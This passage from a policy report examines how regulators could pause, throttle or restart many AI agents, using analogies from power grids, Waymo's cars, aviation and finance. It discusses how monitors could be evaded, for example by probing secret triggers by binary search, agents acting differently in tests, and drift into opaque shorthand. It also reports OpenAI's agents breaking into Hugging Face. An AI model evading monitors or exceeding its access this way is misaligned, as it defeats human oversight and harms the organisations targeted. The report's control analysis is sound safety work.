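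Suppose solar panels are producing 9 GW when a surplus of 1 GW pushes the frequency to 50.2 Hz. If they all switch off, the surplus becomes a shortage of 8 GW. The reserve covers 3 GW, leaving the grid 5 GW short.

A German ordinance of July 2012 required inverters to be retrofitted within three years. Under the new rules, inverters reduce their output continuously as the frequency rises, an engineer told Clean Energy Wire. This happens between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz. Older inverters that could not do this were given different cut-off frequencies so that they would disconnect from the grid a few at a time.

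Both methods have much the same effect on the grid. If solar output falls evenly from 9 GW to zero as the frequency rises from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz, each 0.1 Hz rise removes about 0.7 GW. The 1 GW surplus is gone by about 50.34 Hz, leaving the other 8 GW on the grid.

Retrofitting the solar systems was slow because they had so many owners. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), by the German power-network standards body FNN, estimated that the work would cost €65 million to €175 million. pv magazine (2014) reported that upgrades to some 90,000 medium-sized installations had missed a deadline that May because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers all had to take part. The rules exempted systems of 10 kilowatts or less. Grid frequencies as high as 50.2 Hz are extremely rare, so the new settings have had few real tests.

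### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Automatic disconnections helped to black out mainland Spain and Portugal in about 90 seconds. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts (MW) of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the electricity each country was using. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concludes that several weaknesses combined to let the voltage rise too fast.

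Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the wires and the equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, while lightly loaded power lines tend to raise it. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output became less heavily loaded. Both changes raised the voltage, which could cause other plants to disconnect.

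| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage swing back and forth in two episodes. Operators reconnect lines and reduce exports, which ends the swings but raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units drops out |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
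| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

The three large disconnections removed 2,010 MW, only about 8% of Spain's load, but they made the voltage rise faster than anyone could respond. Spain's shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand, and about 42% of their capacity was still disconnected at 12:32.

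Many plants also disconnected too early. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, notes that the voltage on Spain's main 400-kilovolt (kV) grid stayed below its 435 kV limit until 12:33:18, by which time all three groups had disconnected. The panel found that some plants were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than the rules required. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that some disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Even the correct settings left little margin, because plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

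As the frequency fell, automatic load shedding cut off customers in both countries. This is a standard remedy for a power shortage, but the customers' equipment had also been absorbing reactive power. According to Bialek, disconnecting that equipment raised the voltage further, although the investigation found that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid.

The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 928 MW group disconnected, so high voltage is a confirmed cause of only some of those losses. Its simulations support the broader explanation, since they showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the UK energy research centre UKERC (2026), reports that Spain's grid operator had already recognised that renewable plants needed to control voltage and was waiting for regulators to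 approve the change. The operator began authorising plants to do this in October 2025, six months after the blackout.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in front of unlit traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of the junction and forced drivers to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

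As a fallback, the cars treated an unlit signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would also occasionally ask for confirmation before it crossed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Some waited for an answer in streets that were already congested.

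Suppose that ten employees can each answer one request every 30 seconds, or 20 a minute in total. On a normal day, five requests arrive each minute and no car waits long. If 25 arrive each minute during a power cut, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. Waiting cars can also block junctions and delay the rest of the fleet.

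Asking a person for confirmation is a sensible precaution when one car can't interpret a situation, but it becomes a bottleneck when the same event affects the whole fleet, much as all the German solar panels could disconnect at the same frequency. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

When Waymo eventually paused its service, it had the cars pull over and park rather than stop where they were, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross unlit junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. The updated cars will presumably stop less often, but they may cross when a person would have told them to wait. Waymo's account does not give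 the number of stranded cars or the length of the delays, so outsiders cannot use it to measure the improvement.

### California's power to clear an area

California now lets emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the rule on 28 April 2026 as part of a package described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rule implements a 2024 law, so the December power cut did not prompt it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

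Under California's new DMV rules, when an official sends an autonomous vehicle company an electronic "geofencing" message marking an area on a map, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. Companies must also answer calls from police and fire crews within 30 seconds. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes the DMV's warning that vehicles that violate a geofencing restriction may face permit limits or suspension.

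News reports leave it unclear whether the two-minute deadline in these orders applies to the company's instruction or to the cars' departure. California Insider describes officials asking a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, which could mean either. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* refers to clearing the vehicles themselves within two minutes. The difference matters in a traffic jam, because a car travels two-thirds of a mile in two minutes at 20 miles an hour but may not reach the next corner in gridlock.

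The rule suits a fire or a crash, where the cars must move out of the way. It would have been less useful in December, when the power cut affected nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city and some cars could not proceed until staff answered. Clearing a large area could also send hundreds of cars into the same few streets outside it.

The package gives the DMV another option besides stopping a company completely. CDLLife, a news site for truck drivers, reports that the regulator can restrict a fleet's size, where it drives, its speed and the weather in which it operates. After a failure like the one in December, the DMV could let a company keep running with half its cars, or bar its cars from going near unlit signals until the company had fixed the fault.

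### Holding aircraft on the ground

Air traffic managers can slow a whole network without stopping any aircraft in flight. When bad weather reduces the number of planes that can land at an airport, the US aviation authority may start a ground delay programme. The programme assigns later take-off times to flights that have not yet left, so that they wait at the departure airport instead of circling above their destination.

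Suppose an airport normally receives 60 flights an hour, and fog cuts this to 30 from noon. If every flight left on time, 30 aircraft would be circling and burning fuel by 1pm. A flight due at 1pm cannot land until 2pm, so managers delay its departure by an hour. They delay only flights still on the ground, and those already in the air keep their places in the landing order.

Managers have to act on a forecast, because they must delay a two-hour flight before it takes off. If the fog clears early, the runway may stand idle while aircraft wait hundreds of miles away. Programmes often exempt flights from distant airports because managers would have to delay them long before anyone could be sure of the weather.

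The programme also has to account for how airlines respond to its rules. If an airline lost its landing slot whenever it reported a cancellation, it would have a reason not to report one, and the slot might go unused. The US system allocates slots according to the original schedule and lets an airline that cancels one flight use the slot for another. A regulator that rationed activity among AI agents would similarly need to ensure that an agent did not lose out by reporting that it no longer needed its share.

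In the most drastic stop in US aviation, on 11 September 2001, the authorities banned take-offs and ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest suitable airport. About 4,500 aircraft had to keep flying, with controllers still at work, until they could land.

### How to design a safer stop

None of these cases involved stopping software agents that adapt to one another. The German inverters and the Spanish plants' protection systems followed fixed settings. Waymo's cars are agents, but the company's account describes a shared procedure that overloaded its staff, not cars that learned from each other during the power cut. Airlines change their strategies in response to delays, but they are run by people. The cases are therefore good evidence that stopping many machines at once can cause harm, but weaker evidence about how adaptive agents would respond to the remedies.

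Stopping agents gradually works if people or other machines can take over at the same pace. Suppose AI agents answer 600 calls an hour for an ambulance service, and every ten minutes enough staff arrive to handle another 100 calls an hour. Handing over the work in six steps takes an hour and leaves no calls unanswered, whereas stopping the agents immediately would leave most calls unanswered at first. But if the agents were sending ambulances to the wrong addresses, even ten minutes might be too long to wait. The regulator would then need spare staff on duty all the time, which is expensive.

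A stop can also apply first to work that has not started. An operator of delivery drones could ground those still at the depot and let the others land, as air traffic managers do with aircraft. Agents that make payments could similarly refuse new orders but complete transfers already under way, so that no buyer has paid for goods the seller will not release.

Varied thresholds help only when each departure relieves the pressure on those that remain. When a German solar panel switches off at high frequency, the frequency falls, so other panels can stay connected. In Spain, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the others. Suppose ten plants have cut-offs one kilovolt apart, from 421 to 430 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kV. At 421 kV the first plant disconnects, which raises the voltage to 422.5 kV and disconnects the second, and the rest soon follow. Varying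 the thresholds would slow this collapse slightly but not prevent it. In such a system, as in the simulated bank run, a rule that keeps participants in place is more useful than one that staggers their exits.

Adaptive agents would make it even harder to keep stopping thresholds varied, because the first agent to stop loses the most business, so operators would choose the highest threshold they could. A regulator would have to assign the thresholds, and could rotate them so that the same agents did not always stop first.

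Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential functions from a general pause, but these functions are hard to list. In Spain, the grid needed solar plants to absorb reactive power, but they did this as a by-product of generating electricity and stopped when generation stopped. Load shedding can also remove something the grid needs. Power Magazine explains that many neighbourhoods now have solar panels, so cutting one off to save power may also cut off useful supply. A list of exemptions drawn up when those neighbourhoods only consumed electricity would now be wrong. Someone other than the operator should keep the list, since operators could abuse this exemption like any other.

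Restarting needs practice as well. After the Iberian blackout, Portugal took up to 12 hours to restore its grid and Spain up to 16. Attempts to restart local areas from their own power plants failed in Galicia, Toledo, Andalusia and several other places, so operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Some generators would not start, and phone systems failed. Solar panels that operators could not control made small, newly restarted areas unstable.

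The panel recommended realistic restart tests at least every three years, clear rules for when solar panels may reconnect, and communications that work for at least 24 hours without the public phone network. These recommendations are voluntary. Agents returning from a pause could also cause a surge, since each may have a queue of postponed work. Operators could restart them in groups or add a random delay, as Britain requires for car chargers. They could also rehearse by stopping and restarting a small section at a quiet time, but this would not reveal faults that appear only when everything restarts together.

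## What would a regulator need before applying these rules to AI agents?

To pause, slow or restart a group of AI agents, a regulator would need to see what they were doing, know who operated them, recognise trouble early and have the power to stop them. A stock exchange already has most of these capabilities because it needs them to run a market, but nobody has them for a group of AI agents unless someone has built the agents a shared platform.

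### How a population of agents differs from an exchange

| What a regulator needs | On a stock exchange | Among AI agents with no shared platform |
|---|---|---|
| A single point through which actions pass | The computer that matches orders | None, since agents use many websites, payment systems and messaging services |
| Known participants | Member firms, which send in all the orders | Anyone who can run the software |
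| An agreed measure of trouble | A fall in a price or an index | None that covers shopping, deliveries and emergency calls alike |
| A common clock | The exchange's own record of when each order arrived | Separate logs, each with its own clock |
| Power to cancel transactions | The exchange can cancel trades at absurd prices | The two parties have to agree, or go to court |
| A legal mandate | Rules that firms accept when they join | No rules that every operator has accepted |

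A single point of control matters most for a pause. An exchange can pause trading without its traders' cooperation, because no trade can happen once its computer stops matching orders. To pause agents that deal directly with hundreds of businesses, a regulator would have to contact every operator and rely on each to comply.

Without a common clock, investigators may not be able to tell cause from effect. Suppose one company's agent sells at 10:00:03 and another company's agent reacts at 10:00:06. If the second company's clock runs five seconds slow, the reaction will appear in its log at 10:00:01, before the sale that caused it.

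Cancellation is also harder between companies. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation, its operator can't reverse that commitment alone. The other organisation may already have shipped the goods or hired a subcontractor, and people or courts may take a long time to resolve a dispute.

The comparison makes exchanges look slightly better placed than they are. In May 2010, orders moved from one exchange to another that was still trading, so a whole share market has no single point of control either unless its exchanges coordinate. Some physical systems are also better placed than the table suggests. A grid operator can already tell from the frequency whether car chargers are upsetting the balance of supply and demand, even if it can't tell which ones.

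### Who could impose each measure?

The powers available to a regulator depend on which of Reid and colleagues' three settings the agents are in. A hospital that runs its own ordering agents governs all of them, while companies on a freight marketplace follow the marketplace's rules. In an open environment, such as the public internet, an agent may meet others whose operators haven't agreed to any common rules.

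| Measure | One organisation | Several under shared rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced pause | The organisation | The platform | Nobody for the whole group |
| Strategy reversion | The organisation, if it can still get the old version | Each member, if the rules require it | Each operator, for its own agents only |
| Timing and size of updates | The organisation, with its model supplier | The shared rules, if members let someone check | Nobody for the whole group, though a developer can stage its own releases |
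| Limits on numbers and messages | The organisation | The platform | Each website or service, for its own traffic only |
| Delays and cancellation periods | The organisation | The platform | Each payment company or seller, for its own transactions only |

A company can easily misclassify itself as governing a whole system because it built all of the system's original agents. If customers start sending their own agents to its help desk, the system also contains agents that the company can't stop or inspect.

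In the open column, several operators would have to act together to halt a failure that spread through services they all use. Reid and colleagues find that nobody has convened those operators to plan for this, and that the legal position of an operator who triggered a wide halt is unclear. For example, a payment company that stopped all purchases by agents might be liable if a patient's medicine failed to arrive as a result.

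A developer whose model runs many of the agents could also stop those that use the model through the developer's servers. Agents running on downloaded copies would continue.

A government could act on the machines that run the agents. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes circuit breakers for individual facilities, countries and the world. At the national level, authorities could order emergency shutdowns, cut off parts of a network or restrict computing power. They wouldn't have to know who owned the agents, but they would also stop everything else on those machines.

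In this design, a compromised circuit breaker should disconnect the system by default. That default would suit a group of trading agents but would be a poor one for agents that answer ambulance calls, because disconnecting them would itself cause harm.

### Fourteen false alarms a day

Gruetzemacher argues that circuit breakers for accidental failures could be introduced now with fairly little political difficulty, because markets, power grids and nuclear reactors already have similar devices. But the framework doesn't cover how to detect those failures, and a breaker that trips when nothing is wrong could quickly become unpopular.

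Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 groups of agents and checks each one every minute, which makes 1.44 million checks a day. Even if only one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor would cause about 14 unneeded pauses a day.

Each group would have one of these pauses about every ten weeks. If a pause lasted an hour, people with shopping agents might hardly notice, but an ambulance service would have to find extra staff at short notice about five times a year.

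Most alarms would also be false. If each group had a real crisis once in ten years, the regulator would see about 100 crises a year and more than 5,000 false alarms. Even if the monitor caught every crisis, only about one alarm in 54 would be real. People who review mostly false alarms may stop looking closely. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting how many cases each reviewer handles, and adding known failures to the cases to measure how many the reviewers catch.

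The regulator could instead require two alarms in a row before a pause. If the errors were independent, the whole system would have one unneeded pause about every 19 years. But errors often persist, and a faulty data feed that caused the first alarm would probably cause the second as well. Waiting another minute can also be costly. Knight Capital's router, for example, made about 90,000 trades a minute.

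False alarms do less damage when the automatic response is milder. The monitor could slow a group of agents down automatically and leave a full stop to a person. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns, which would cut off power or other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do so much damage. An automatic breaker with an extreme threshold might still be useful where people may already have lost the ability to order a shutdown.

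### What should the monitor measure?

Price is of little use for monitoring agents that book deliveries or direct traffic. A regulator could instead measure how many agents do the same thing at once. Reid and colleagues suggest watching for large numbers of shopping agents that switch sellers together. If about 100 out of 1,000 agents normally switched each day, a day with 400 would be strong evidence that they were reacting to the same signal.

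Four hundred extra customers going to one seller would not be evidence of harm, because the seller might have cut its prices. The regulator would also need to know how much the system could absorb. The extra customers would be no problem for a seller with room for 10,000, but they could overwhelm one with room for 300.

Recovery speed can give an earlier warning than either, as in the staged release of navigation software. In the two-road model, a small imbalance takes about four mornings to fall to a tenth of its size with 150,000 cars, but about 22 with 190,000, just below the threshold. But real traffic has so many small disturbances that it may be hard to track the recovery from any one of them.

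Tomašev and colleagues would also map which agents deal with one another, to find clusters that are gaining control of resources or starting to work as a unit. A platform could draw this map from its own records, but in an open environment nobody sees enough of the interactions. Reid and colleagues say methods that work from partial information are at an early stage.

Reading the agents' messages may become less useful over time, because agents that work together can drift into shorthand that people don't understand, even without intending to hide anything. Measures of timing, volume and results would still work.

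### Setting a threshold without past crises

Regulators who chose the triggers for share markets could look at decades of daily prices. No similar record exists for AI agents. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly contain failures that caused visible harm, while companies tend not to disclose smaller ones. A duty to report near misses would help, but the record would take years to build.

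Where a system has a known limit, the regulator can work backwards from it to set a threshold, as in the earlier example of roads that become dangerous at an imbalance of 30 percentage points. Otherwise, it would have to test the agents until they failed. It could put them in an isolated copy of their environment, delay some replies, switch off some services, and add more agents until the group broke down. It would then set the threshold well below that point.

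Such a test has to include agents from different companies. According to an essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents. The essay calls for neutral test environments. Reid and colleagues report that several projects are now developing shared ones.

Agents may behave differently in tests than when real money is at stake. Test results can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of other agents, and six months later is competing with dozens. A threshold should therefore have an expiry date.

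A regulator could also run the monitor in a trial without letting it pause anything. With 1,000 groups and the error rate above, the regulator would see about 100 false alarms in a week, enough to estimate that rate reasonably well. But it might take years to find out how many crises the monitor misses. The trial also would not reveal any magnet effect, because agents that face no real pause have no reason to rush to act before one.

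### Should the triggers be secret?

Tomašev and colleagues and Reid and colleagues both want to hide the triggers from the agents, whereas stock exchanges publish theirs. Tomašev and colleagues base their case on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. If a market pauses any group that sends 10,000 messages a minute, a group that knows the limit could send 9,990 indefinitely. They would both hide the measures and keep changing them, an approach they compare to a financial audit. They would also withhold details of the market's structure and monitoring systems.

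One argument for publishing the limits and triggers is that operators can't design an agent to stay within a limit they don't know, or prepare a fallback for a pause without knowing when one might come. Publication also protects operators from arbitrary treatment, because a company could show that its agents had never reached the trigger. If the trigger were secret, the company would have to trust the regulator, and independent researchers couldn't check whether the rule worked.

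Secrecy may not last, either. Suppose a hidden throttle starts somewhere between 1,000 and 100,000 messages a minute. An agent that could test it without penalty could find the level to within 1% in about nine tries, by repeatedly halving the range. Large companies could afford more tests than small ones, so secrecy might just give them an advantage. Changing the level often would make it harder to find, but would also make planning harder for honest operators.

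Whether a regulator should publish a trigger depends largely on whether it measures the harm itself or only a sign of it. If a power line can carry 100 megawatts, chargers that keep their total at 99 are doing what the regulator wants. But the number of messages agents send is only a sign of trouble, and a group that stays just below a message limit could still be dangerous. This suggests that the regulator should publish limits on load or capacity and keep at least some of the warning signs secret. An independent auditor could see the secret ones, and the regulator could publish each one after using it.

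Neither proposal reports a test of secret triggers. Experimenters could test them by giving the same agents a published trigger in some trials and a hidden one in others. If agents rush to act before a published trigger is reached, hiding it might prevent the rush, or might make them rush earlier because they don't know how close it is.

### Finding out whose agents they are

A regulator needs to be able to find an agent's operator before it can pause the agent. Tomašev and colleagues would require each agent to register before entering a market and to have an unforgeable identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. The same would apply to any agents it created. Each running copy would need its own identifier, since thousands of identical copies could otherwise appear in the records as one agent.

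Registration on the open internet is much harder. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner. A regulator who counted accounts would have little idea how many independent decision-makers there were.

Technical standards for proving an agent's identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare the missing body to Let's Encrypt, a free service that gives websites the certificates they use for secure connections. Such a body would also need a way to withdraw credentials. Current systems without a central authority mostly rely on credentials expiring quickly. If credentials lasted a day, a banned agent could keep using one for up to 24 hours. Shortening that to an hour would mean issuing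 about 720 credentials a month to an agent that ran continuously.

Stopping a registered agent may not stop its work, because other agents it has handed tasks to can keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend passing a shutdown order down to every agent in the chain and giving each agent a time limit in case the order doesn't arrive.

Identifying the agents involved also doesn't show which of them caused the problem. When thousands of reasonable purchases add up to a surge, no single agent is to blame. This matters less for a pause, which only requires the regulator to reach everyone involved, than for reversion, which works only if the regulator knows which strategies to change.

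### How long it took after the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 gives some idea of how long it takes to trace agents' actions to their operator.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that many of the key events took place from 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI later asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, eight days after that period ended.

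Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that after an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, but they had already been revoked. Access had therefore ended before OpenAI knew that its own agents had used it. A target can sometimes protect itself without knowing who is responsible, but a regulator who wanted to stop the agents at their source would not have known whom to contact.

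This should have been an easy case, because one company ran all the agents and controlled the records of what they did. Attribution among agents from twenty companies could take longer, and a failure as fast as Knight Capital's would be over within an hour. But the agents were running with reduced safeguards. According to a heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If the company's assessment is right, OpenAI may take less time with agents that customers use. The report also includes plans for closer monitoring and a centralised response to incidents.

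OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company decided what to stop and when to restart. The pause applied to training new models, not to agents already working for customers, and it didn't bind any competitor. It shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay after a serious incident, but not that companies would pause working agents during a crisis while their rivals carried on.

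### The cost of being paused alone

Suppose agents from ten companies compete for 1,000 delivery slots a day, and each company normally gets 100. If a regulator pauses one company's agents for a quarter of the day, the other nine take the 25 slots it would have booked. The company loses business, and the booking server is as busy as before. Pausing one company's agents makes sense if they are causing the trouble, but if the cause is the total number of requests, the pause has to cover all ten companies.

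Voluntary restraint has the same weakness. Reid and colleagues expect a company whose agents limit their use of a shared resource to lose out quickly to companies whose agents don't. Tomašev and colleagues have a similar worry about safety checks, which make agents slower and more expensive to run. They suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more. This could work if customers cared about the certificate, but each customer gains little from an agent that helps keep the whole market stable.

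Activity can also move to places the rules don't cover. The share orders that changed exchanges in 2010 stayed under the same regulators, but an AI agent could move to a platform in another country, or continue a negotiation on a different messaging service because the other side asked it to. An operator can limit its agents to a list of approved services, and a shared platform could require this of all its members, but the restriction would also stop agents from using new services that were safe.

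Tomašev and colleagues call for international agreement on basic standards, so that no country becomes a safe haven for badly behaved agents. Until then, a regulator would have the most influence over agents that depend on fixed local infrastructure. A charger needs the local grid and a delivery robot needs local streets, but a trading agent can run almost anywhere.

### Could agents be easier to regulate than a single model?

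Despite these difficulties, Tomašev and colleagues argue that a system of many agents may be "more governable" than one very powerful model. Nobody can fully inspect how a large model reaches its decisions, but a regulator could record, delay, tax or block the messages and payments that agents exchange when they trade. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, an agent in one part of the market could reach certain other parts only through a slow, monitored gateway.

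Britain's rule for car chargers supports the argument on a small scale. The random delay works whatever software a charger uses, and the government doesn't have to understand how each charger schedules charging. A regulator could limit agents' messages or delay their purchases in the same way, without solving the much harder problem of understanding what goes on inside a model.

A single model is easier to correct because its developer knows where it is running. OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o in about a day because it controlled every copy. With many agents, a regulator may see each interaction and still have nobody to contact. It may also fail to recognise a dangerous pattern, since each message and payment in it can look normal.

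The argument also assumes that somebody has built the market, with its directory, gateways and records. Whoever ran the market would have great power, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the agents themselves might take control of it. An operator could disable the safeguards or use them to shut out a competitor, and keeping the triggers secret would make either abuse harder for outsiders to notice. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving several independent bodies the authority to investigate and intervene.

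The claim is therefore much stronger for a purpose-built market than for agents that already meet on the open internet. The SIPRI essay warns that adding safeguards after a technology has spread is often costly. A new platform could admit only agents with registration, shared records and a tested way to stop them. A regulator that waited until agents were in wide use would first have to find their operators.

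## What do existing laws and regulators provide?

Existing laws give regulators good tools for stopping one firm's trading program, but few for stabilising a group of agents that are all working as intended. The most detailed rules are in finance, and they already apply to automated trading whatever technology is used. AI laws are newer, and the few that deal with stopping mostly require that people be able to switch off a single system.

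### Kill switches and order checks for automated traders

RTS 6, the EU's main regulation for firms that trade automatically, has applied since January 2018. It covers trading in which a computer decides the details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. Trading by an AI agent that places its own orders fits this definition.

Each firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every exchange where it trades. The firm must also know which program, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Exchanges have their own kill switch, which they can use after a regulator suspends a firm. Neither switch reverses completed trades.

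RTS 6 also requires firms to check orders automatically before sending them and to block any that are too large, too numerous or priced too far from the market. Another control counts how many times a strategy has been repeated and disables it at a set number, until a designated employee turns it back on. A control like this could have stopped Knight Capital's router early in its 4 million trades.

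Before introducing or substantially updating a trading program, a firm must test it away from the live market and check that it will not contribute to disorderly trading. Every year, the firm must also test whether its systems can cope with twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months.

The kill switch and the order checks work whatever an agent learns while trading. The duty to test suits such an agent less well, because it depends on a "substantial update" and RTS 6 doesn't specify how much a strategy must change before the change counts as one. Suppose an agent learns to react to falling prices 1% more strongly each trading day. After 70 days it reacts about twice as strongly as the version the firm tested, although nobody has installed an update. The annual review might reveal the change, but possibly months late.

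The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit, look like mistakes in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, so a customer's AI agent cannot relax them. The SEC's case against Knight was its first under this rule.

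The rule doesn't require brokers to test strategies or have a kill switch by that name. The US futures regulator proposed more detailed rules in 2015, including requirements for systems to cancel orders, but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead. The American approach is less demanding, but it suits learning agents in one respect, because a broker can cap what an agent does without knowing what it has learned or when.

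Neither rulebook limits the combined orders of different firms. Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent that may sell at most $2 million of shares in a few minutes. If all the agents react to the same headline, they could sell $2 billion, about half the size of the fund's order in the 2010 flash crash, while every firm complies with the rules. Beyond the limits for individual firms, the law relies on the market halts and order-to-trade limits covered earlier.

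### What the Bank of England is studying

In January 2026, British MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI. They thought this approach exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank was working with authorities in other countries on tests of herding, in which agents sell together and deepen a fall in prices.

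Breeden went further in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (2026). She said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She argued that regulators now had to ask whether the financial system could "observe and contain" the behaviour of AI models, as well as whether each firm could use them well.

The Bank is experimenting with simulations alongside Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design could lead to herding. Breeden listed several remedies that this work could explore. One is to write public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Another is guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

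The Bank wrote that more sophisticated governance "may be needed", and left it to the research to determine whether markets need such guardrails. Press reports made these plans sound firmer than they were. The news site CNA wrote that the Bank had "signalled the need for bespoke AI regulation". Breeden also discussed balancing innovation and stability in a September interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* (2026).

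The speech does not specify what would trigger a halt, how long it would last, what conditions would allow a restart, or whether it would stop everyone or only AI agents. Halting only AI agents would require a way to recognise their orders. European trading records already identify the program behind an order, but not whether it runs on the same AI model as thousands of others. The mention of "faulty" models may also be too narrow, since a group of agents can crash a market even when none of them is faulty.

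The part of the speech about cyberattacks comes closer to reversion. Breeden asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch. She also raised the possibility that one bank could take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian programme that began in 2022. A regulator could require these fallbacks before a crisis, but she suggested them for firms whose systems had failed, not for agents whose strategies had destabilised a market.

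### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. On 10 June 2026 it published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which offers banks and other firms a menu of 12 practices, none of them legally binding.

The draft's concept of a kill switch is broader than the one in RTS 6. It covers anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover in which people take back control of the work. A gradual handover would suit a bank whose customers still need to make payments while its agents are out of action.

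The FSB also suggests that firms limit an agent's interactions with other agents, data and computer systems until they are confident that it can interact safely. It recommends testing how agents interact before and after release. The guidance is one of the few official statements that treat interaction as a risk in its own right. But each firm judges its own agents, so the guidance does not address the lack of testing between companies.

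The final version came out on 15 October 2026. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it tells firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, and says more intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. It no longer suggests that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a new warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they receive new tools or prompts.

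Approval by a person works well for one unusual payment but may work badly in a market shock, when every agent could need approval at once and leave staff with a backlog like the one at Waymo. Breeden thinks it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything agents do. Requiring approval is compatible with that view if firms reserve it for a small number of risky actions, but a sell-off can consist entirely of small, routine ones.

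### The EU AI Act's stop button

The EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it and stop it "in a safe state". The company that builds the system must provide this ability, and the organisation that uses the system must assign someone to oversee it. That organisation must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

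These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used in listed sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The listed areas include dispatching ambulances and managing the safety of electricity supply, but not trading shares. A trading agent can therefore be subject to RTS 6 without being a high-risk system under the AI Act.

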